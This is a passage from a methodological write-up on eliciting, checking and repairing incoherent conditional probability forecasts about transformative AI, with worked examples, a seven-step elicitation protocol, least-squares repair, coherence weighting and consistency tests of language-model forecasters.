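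Wright and colleagues are less optimistic. In their earlier study, calculating the probabilities of combined events from people's simpler answers did not improve calibration, and more coherent people were no better calibrated than others. They warn that combining biased answers magnifies the bias. This is a serious risk for long chains. If each of five factors is a tenth too high, their product is 61% too high. The law of total probability takes a weighted average instead, so if both of Ruth's conditional forecasts are five points too high, her derived P(U) is also five points too high, plus or minus the effect of any error in P(C).

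The two findings are compatible because they concern different calculations. Kleinmuntz and colleagues split one event according to whether another was true, which is how a crux splits U. But general knowledge questions already have answers, and students tend to be overconfident about them, so making their answers less extreme helps. If a forecaster has good reasons to put extinction at 0.25%, making the estimate less extreme could do harm. Wright and colleagues add that when events are too far in the future to check forecasts against them, the researcher can only make sure that the forecasts are coherent. They recommend letting people break the problem down however they prefer.

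More structure does not always help. Intelligence organisations teach a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts weigh each piece of evidence against every hypothesis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* tested this method and found that analysts who used it were less accurate and less coherent than those who did not.

Deriving P(U), like imputing P(U|not-C), removes the evidence of a conflict. Two safeguards are to ask for P(U) anyway and to derive it from several cruxes. Suppose Ruth also gives a 20% chance to a collapse in spending on AI chips by the end of 2028, and puts transformative AI by 2035 at 10% if spending collapses and 35% if it doesn't. These answers imply a P(U) of 30%, while her answers about automated research imply 40%. At least one set must be wrong, although each is coherent by itself.

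### A protocol for one crux

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for conditional forecasts. The following procedure therefore combines methods that have some support with precautions against the misunderstandings described earlier. It takes too long for 75 candidates, but a researcher could use it for a short list. Ruth again starts with 30%, 50%, 60% and 20%.

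1. **Describe both outcomes as news.** Ruth imagines reading in January 2029 that AI systems carried out most of the research at a leading AI company without human direction during 2028. The alternative is news that people were still doing or directing most of it at every such company. This wording makes clear that she is learning about C and not bringing it about. She also says in a sentence what she pictures in each case.

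2. **Ask for P(U) with nothing supposed.** The interview script that McCaslin and colleagues published tells interviewers not to accept a conditional answer here, such as a forecast that holds only "if we do nothing from this point on". Ruth says 30%.

3. **Ask for counts.** Out of 100 futures, Ruth expects C in 50. U happens in 30 of these, and in 10 of the other 50. The researcher asks about the futures without C first for half of the participants, to find out whether the order matters, and does not yet show anyone the total.

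4. **Ask for P(U) again.** The researcher hides the earlier answers. Suppose Ruth now says 35%, because thinking about the futures without C reminded her of slower routes to transformative AI. Her counts imply 40%, so about half of the original 10-point gap was a change of mind, and five points are still unexplained.

5. **Show the table and ask what looks wrong.** Ruth sees that her counts give 40 futures with U, and that C comes first in 30 of them. She may change any number or leave the conflict as it is. Suppose she realises that she had counted futures in which AI only assists with research, and reduces the futures with C from 50 to 40. She still puts U at 60% with C and 20% without it, which makes 24 futures and 12 futures. She accepts the resulting P(U) of 36%.

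6. **Keep every version.** The researcher records the first answers, the changes and Ruth's reasons. Her final answers give the crux a score of 13% of maximum VOI, compared with 45% if the researcher had imputed P(U|not-C) from her first three.

7. **Repeat the questions some weeks later.** The researcher again hides the earlier answers. If Ruth gives the same P(C) and P(U|not-C) but now says 50% for P(U|C), her P(U) becomes 32% and the score falls to 8%. The researcher should then report both scores, since the difference between them is the best available measure of how far to trust either.

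## Checking and repairing answers after they are given

Once a survey has closed, the researcher can no longer prompt people to revise their answers and has to work with the probabilities they gave, some of which will conflict. The researcher can measure how badly the probabilities conflict, adjust them until they are coherent, give less weight to people whose answers are incoherent, or exclude those people. Each choice can produce a different list of cruxes.

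### How far answers are from coherence

Ruth's first four answers were 30% for P(U), 50% for P(C), 60% for P(U|C) and 20% for P(U|not-C). The last three imply 40% for P(U), so her total-probability gap was 10 points. Measuring the gap in points understates conflicts between very low forecasts. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) instead compares the natural logarithms of the odds, which puts Ruth's gap at 0.44. A sceptic who states 0.1%, and whose other answers imply 1.1%, has a gap of only one point but 2.4 in log-odds.

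Both versions compare P(U) with the other three answers taken together. Another measure is how much all the numbers would have to change to become coherent. The idea goes back to a 2006 paper by Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi, and *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) describes its principle as "minimal mutilation". The researcher finds the coherent set of numbers closest to the stated one. The distance between the two sets is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* gives the example of someone who assigns 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% to four possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Taking five points off each makes them add up to 100%, so the distance is 10 points. Ruth's distance is 7.8 points.

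A third measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting at the stated probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculate the largest such profit per dollar of tickets, valuing each ticket at what it pays if it wins. For unconditional forecasts, they show that this profit equals the smallest amount by which every probability must be allowed to move to make the forecasts coherent. The package of bets against Ruth contained tickets worth $340 and cost her $10 in every outcome, or 2.9 cents per dollar, and no other package guarantees a higher rate. To become coherent, her numbers would each have to move by 4.2 points. The two figures differ because two of her bets are conditional.

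### The least-squares repair

The set that minimizes the distance also serves as a repair. Raising Ruth's P(U) by one point closes the gap by one point, and lowering either conditional forecast by one point closes it by 0.5. Lowering P(C) by one point closes it by only 0.4, because her two conditional forecasts are 40 points apart. The repair with the smallest sum of squared changes moves each number roughly in proportion to its effect on the gap. The squares of 1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1.66, and dividing the 10-point gap by 1.66 gives 6.0. P(U) therefore rises by 6.0 points, P(C) falls by 2.4, and the conditional forecasts fall by 3.0 each. After a small correction, needed because the law multiplies some of these numbers together, P(U) is 36.0%, P(C) is 47.6%, and the conditional forecasts are 57.1% and 16.8%. The crux then scores 14% of maximum VOI.

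This calculation treats all four answers as equally reliable. A researcher who trusts some answers less can divide each change by the error expected in that answer before squaring it. The table shows the result when one answer has twice the expected error of the others.

| Least reliable answer | P(U) | P(C) | U given C | U given not-C | Percent of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 48% | 57% | 17% | 14% |
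| P(U) | 39% | 49% | 59% | 19% | 13% |
| P(C) | 35% | 42% | 58% | 17% | 14% |
| U given C | 34% | 49% | 52% | 18% | 10% |
| U given not-C | 34% | 48% | 58% | 12% | 20% |

The scores vary much less than the 4% to 45% that came from changing a single answer, because every repair here spreads the correction over several answers. This assumes that Ruth's error was also spread over several answers, and nothing in her numbers supports that. In the seven-step protocol, Ruth lowered P(C) to 40% and kept both conditional forecasts. The least-squares repair reaches the same P(U) as she did and nearly the same score, but it lowers the two forecasts she kept and makes only a quarter of her correction to P(C). Anyone else with the same four answers would get the same repair, whatever the reason for their mistake. Repair also doesn't help Nadia, because her answers about an imposed policy could satisfy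 the law of total probability even though she answered the wrong question.

The repair also doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) note in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that moving to the nearest coherent set always improves accuracy when the rules involve only addition and subtraction. The law of total probability involves multiplication, so this result doesn't cover it. Under the Brier penalties used earlier for Ruth and her rival, the repaired numbers do better than Ruth's if U happens and worse if it doesn't. When U doesn't happen, the repair raises the penalty from 0.700 to 0.731 if C happens and from 0.380 to 0.384 if C doesn't.

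Repair helps against spurious cruxes, provided the researcher has asked for all four probabilities. The forecaster who regards C as irrelevant gives 80% for P(C), 30% for P(U) and 33% for P(U|C). Imputing P(U|not C) from these answers gave 18% and a score of 1.5%. If the researcher asks for P(U|not C) instead, and the forecaster says 30%, the least-squares repair leaves the two conditional forecasts about two points apart and the score falls to 0.03%.

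### Whether coherent people are more accurate

Most of the evidence comes from attempts to combine many people's forecasts. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) extended simple averaging to judges who contradict themselves or skip questions. According to Collins and colleagues, that work improved group forecasts of sport and the economy by giving coherent judges more weight, and *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) did the same for a US presidential election.

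*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments in which 58 psychology students judged the probability of four related general-knowledge statements on each of 60 topics. One topic's statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. Repairing the answers made them more accurate, and giving more weight to students whose answers were more coherent improved accuracy further. In a reanalysis of the data by Collins and colleagues, weighting cut the average error by up to 21% compared with a plain average of the repaired answers.

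Weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire than when students saw them together. Collins and colleagues explain that a student who knows the answer will say 100% for Armstrong, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for either, which is coherent without any effort. A student who is guessing has to remember earlier guesses to be coherent. When the statements are next to each other, anyone who can add can give coherent answers without knowing the subject. If a crux survey shows people a table of totals, the researcher can therefore use coherence as a sign of knowledge only by keeping the answers people gave before they saw the table.

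In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), 50 British analysts judged how likely a man was to belong to each of four tribes, using the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him. The four probabilities added up to an average of 177% for analysts told to use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, and 154% for the rest. The correct answers came from Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the twelve facts were independent within each tribe. Repairing the probabilities lowered the average error from 23 to 15 points, and averaging all 50 repaired sets lowered it to 9. Weighting the analysts by coherence did slightly worse than weighting them equally.

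The same paper reports that repair also cut the average error of random numbers from 33 points to 21, about the same proportion as the 35%. Four numbers that add up to far more than 100% will usually become more accurate when they are forced down, even if nobody knows anything about the tribes. The improvement is therefore no evidence of hidden knowledge, although the analysts were better than chance both before and after the repair.

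Collins and colleagues also extended the method to conditional probabilities, in experiments where 2,858 people worked out missing figures about two species of turtle. Weighting by coherence reduced the error by up to 38%. However, the figures supplied in the task determined the right answers, so anyone who followed Bayes' rule would be both coherent and correct. Four participants answered 50% to everything, which was perfectly coherent but badly wrong. When the weights strongly favoured coherence, their answers made the averages of large groups worse.

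Other evidence concerns whether more coherent people are also more accurate. Wright and colleagues found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy, but Collins and colleagues argue that those studies were too small and that their coherence scores let opposite errors cancel. They cite *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) as finding that superforecasters do better than other forecasters on measures of logical coherence. In Collins and colleagues' own reanalysis, though, a student's coherence on other general knowledge topics was a poor predictor of accuracy on a given topic.

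None of these studies tested conditional forecasts of events decades away, which nobody can score yet. Both explanations that Collins and colleagues offer for the link are also weaker for such forecasts. Nobody knows the date of transformative AI the way people know who first walked on the moon, and the question doesn't give figures from which Bayes' rule would determine P(U|C). A researcher could still weight forecasters with the formula from the analysts' study, in which the weight is *e* to the power of minus five times the distance. Ruth would then count for about 68% as much as a coherent forecaster, and someone who answered 30% to every question about U would get full weight.

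### Consistency checks on language models

Researchers can run larger tests on language models because they can put each question to a model in a separate session and collect thousands of answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks from questions on forecasting websites and questions generated from news articles. One tests whether a model's forecasts obey the law of total probability. Another, which requires a joint forecast, tests whether P(C)P(U|C) equals P(C and U).

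Their main measure is again a trader's guaranteed profit, but here the market's prices move as the trader buys, which keeps the profit finite. The log score determines the profit. A set of answers fails if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly what a forecaster loses by giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. Ruth's four answers give a profit of 0.011, so they would narrowly fail. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the total-probability check on 47% of the sets from forecasting websites and 45% of those from the news.

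Paleka and colleagues compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions that had already resolved. A positive correlation means that less consistent models tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Forecasting websites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(C)P(U given C) = P(C and U) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | -0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

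Consistency with the law of total probability, which matters most for cruxes, was thus a poor predictor of accuracy. With a different measure, based on statistical tests, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.06, so even the more favourable result did not hold for the news questions. One likely reason is that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the check, as Paleka and colleagues point out. The same forecaster fails the check on joint forecasts, because the joint probability should be half of 50%, or 25%. The correlations also come from no more than 15 combinations of model and prompt, and better models may be both more consistent and more accurate.

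Making a model more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, by asking it related questions and moving its answers to the values the trader would choose. Adjusting with the law of total probability and one related question improved its Brier score on the news questions from 0.185 to 0.172, and using up to three more questions made little difference. Adjusting each forecast to agree with the forecast for the opposite event worsened the score to 0.204. Repeating that adjustment four times also doubled the model's violations of the joint-forecast check.

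Newer models are more coherent, though unevenly. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B alone, incoherence almost disappeared when one prompt contained all 14 questions. It rose when the prompt included an irrelevant remark, such as the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

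Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents, three to four times the profit for the next day's return. This shows that researchers can check coherence long before they can check accuracy, but a stock's daily return in 2035 is far more routine to forecast than transformative AI.

In October 2026, Potash tested whether seven models' answers satisfied the law of total probability. Each model read a set of records, such as several news sources' past reports and whether those reports had proved correct. In separate sessions, it gave the probability of a claim, the probability that one source was careful, the probability of the claim if that source was careful, and the probability of the claim if it was careless. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 differed from what the law requires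 by less than two points on average. The worst of the seven, Claude Haiku 5.5, had an average gap of 0.37 in log-odds, a little smaller than Ruth's.

Potash repeated questions in three wordings to see which gaps between a model's direct answer and the figure calculated from the parts persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equal gaps on average. GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but much of Gemini's inconsistency persisted. Within every model, answers with large gaps were also further from the truth, partly because two estimates that are far apart can't both be right. The gap couldn't be used to tell which estimate was worse. When the two conflicted badly, Gemini's direct answer was usually worse, while for Haiku the calculated figure usually was. Over all questions, the calculated figure beat the direct answer less than half the time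 in every model. This is evidence against always trusting a calculated P(U), although calculating probabilities from parts had helped the business students in Kleinmuntz and colleagues' experiments.

Two of Potash's models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM, also confused learning that C is true with making C true. On one question about imposing a charging method on a set of batteries, they gave the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge that way. Their other numbers for that question were exactly right.

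Training may reduce incoherence further. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes work in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts reduced its violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks. A researcher who uses models as stand-in forecasters should still test them on conditional questions about distant events, because none of this work scored such forecasts.

### Dropping answers or repairing them

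When a survey has asked for only three numbers, repairing incoherent answers can do more harm than dropping them. Omar's answers of 10% for P(U), 30% for P(C) and 60% for P(U|C) break the conjunction bound. The nearest permitted answers are 15.6%, 26.7% and 58.5%, which lie on the bound, so the imputed P(U|not-C) is 0% and the crux scores 58% of maximum VOI. Repairing any answers that break this bound also gives an imputed P(U|not-C) of 0%, because the nearest permitted answers always lie on the bound. Repair would therefore turn a mistake into an exceptionally strong crux, so FRI's choice to drop such answers was safer.

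Dropping incoherent answers also biases the sample. Suppose two people give C a 30% chance and both overstate P(U|C) by 20 points. One puts U at 50% and says 80% instead of 60%. The product of P(C) and P(U|C) is 24%, which is below 50%, so the answers stay in. The other, a sceptic, puts U at 5% and says 30% instead of 10%. The product is 9%, which is above 5%, so these answers are dropped even though the error is the same size. Dropping also removes the sceptics who say that C would raise their estimate of U most, so the remaining sceptics look harder to persuade than sceptics as a whole.

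If the survey asked for all four numbers, the researcher could drop everyone with a gap above some limit. That would remove people who changed their minds while answering, who may have thought hardest about C, and keep everyone who repeated the same figure throughout. Repair keeps everyone, and with four numbers it does not push answers to the edge as it did with Omar's. A reasonable policy is to repair sets of four, drop impossible sets of three, and report how many people from each camp were dropped on each question. The researcher can then check whether the ranking depends on the dropped people by adding them back with repairs like Omar's.

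### Testing a ranking

Ruth has answered questions about two candidate cruxes, automated research and a collapse in spending on AI chips. For the collapse, she gave 20% for P(C), 10% for P(U|C) and 35% for P(U|not-C). These answers are consistent with her P(U) of 30% and score 4.6% of maximum VOI. To check whether automated research is the better crux, the researcher can change each of the four numbers by five points in either direction, repair the set again and record the lowest and highest scores. The researcher can also compare the four repairs that change only one number.

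| Calculation | Automated research | Collapse in chip spending |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares repair | 14% | 4.6% (no repair needed) |
| Each number changed by five points, then repaired | 10% to 18% | 2.6% to 7.4% |
| Only one number repaired | 4.0% to 45% | 4.6% (no repair needed) |

Automated research comes out well ahead if Ruth's errors are small and spread over all her answers, but slightly behind if her only wrong number was P(U|C) and it should have been 40%. The published result should include the range from 4% to 45% and the one repair that reverses the order.

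Five points is a guess at how much Ruth's answers would vary, which the researcher could measure by asking her again. Mellers and colleagues describe a study of family doctors who estimated patients' survival in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates were within 10% of each other in 62% of the repeated cases and more than 20% apart in 13%. If Ruth's answers varied that much, changes of five points would be too small. For someone who puts U at 0.1%, the researcher should halve and double the forecasts instead of adding points.

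Repeating the questions also shows whether an error is passing or lasting, as Potash's three wordings did. If Ruth's gap is 10 points in March, -8 in April and 1 in May, averaging her answers will remove most of it, but averaging won't help if the gap is close to 10 every time.

For a group, the researcher should run these calculations on each person's answers, recompute the group's median score under each repair, and count how often each question stays near the top. Resampling the participants, as Rosenberg and colleagues did, does not replace these steps. In Ruth's case, the order of the two cruxes depends on whether her P(U|C) should be closer to 60% or to 40%, so the researcher should ask her that question again.
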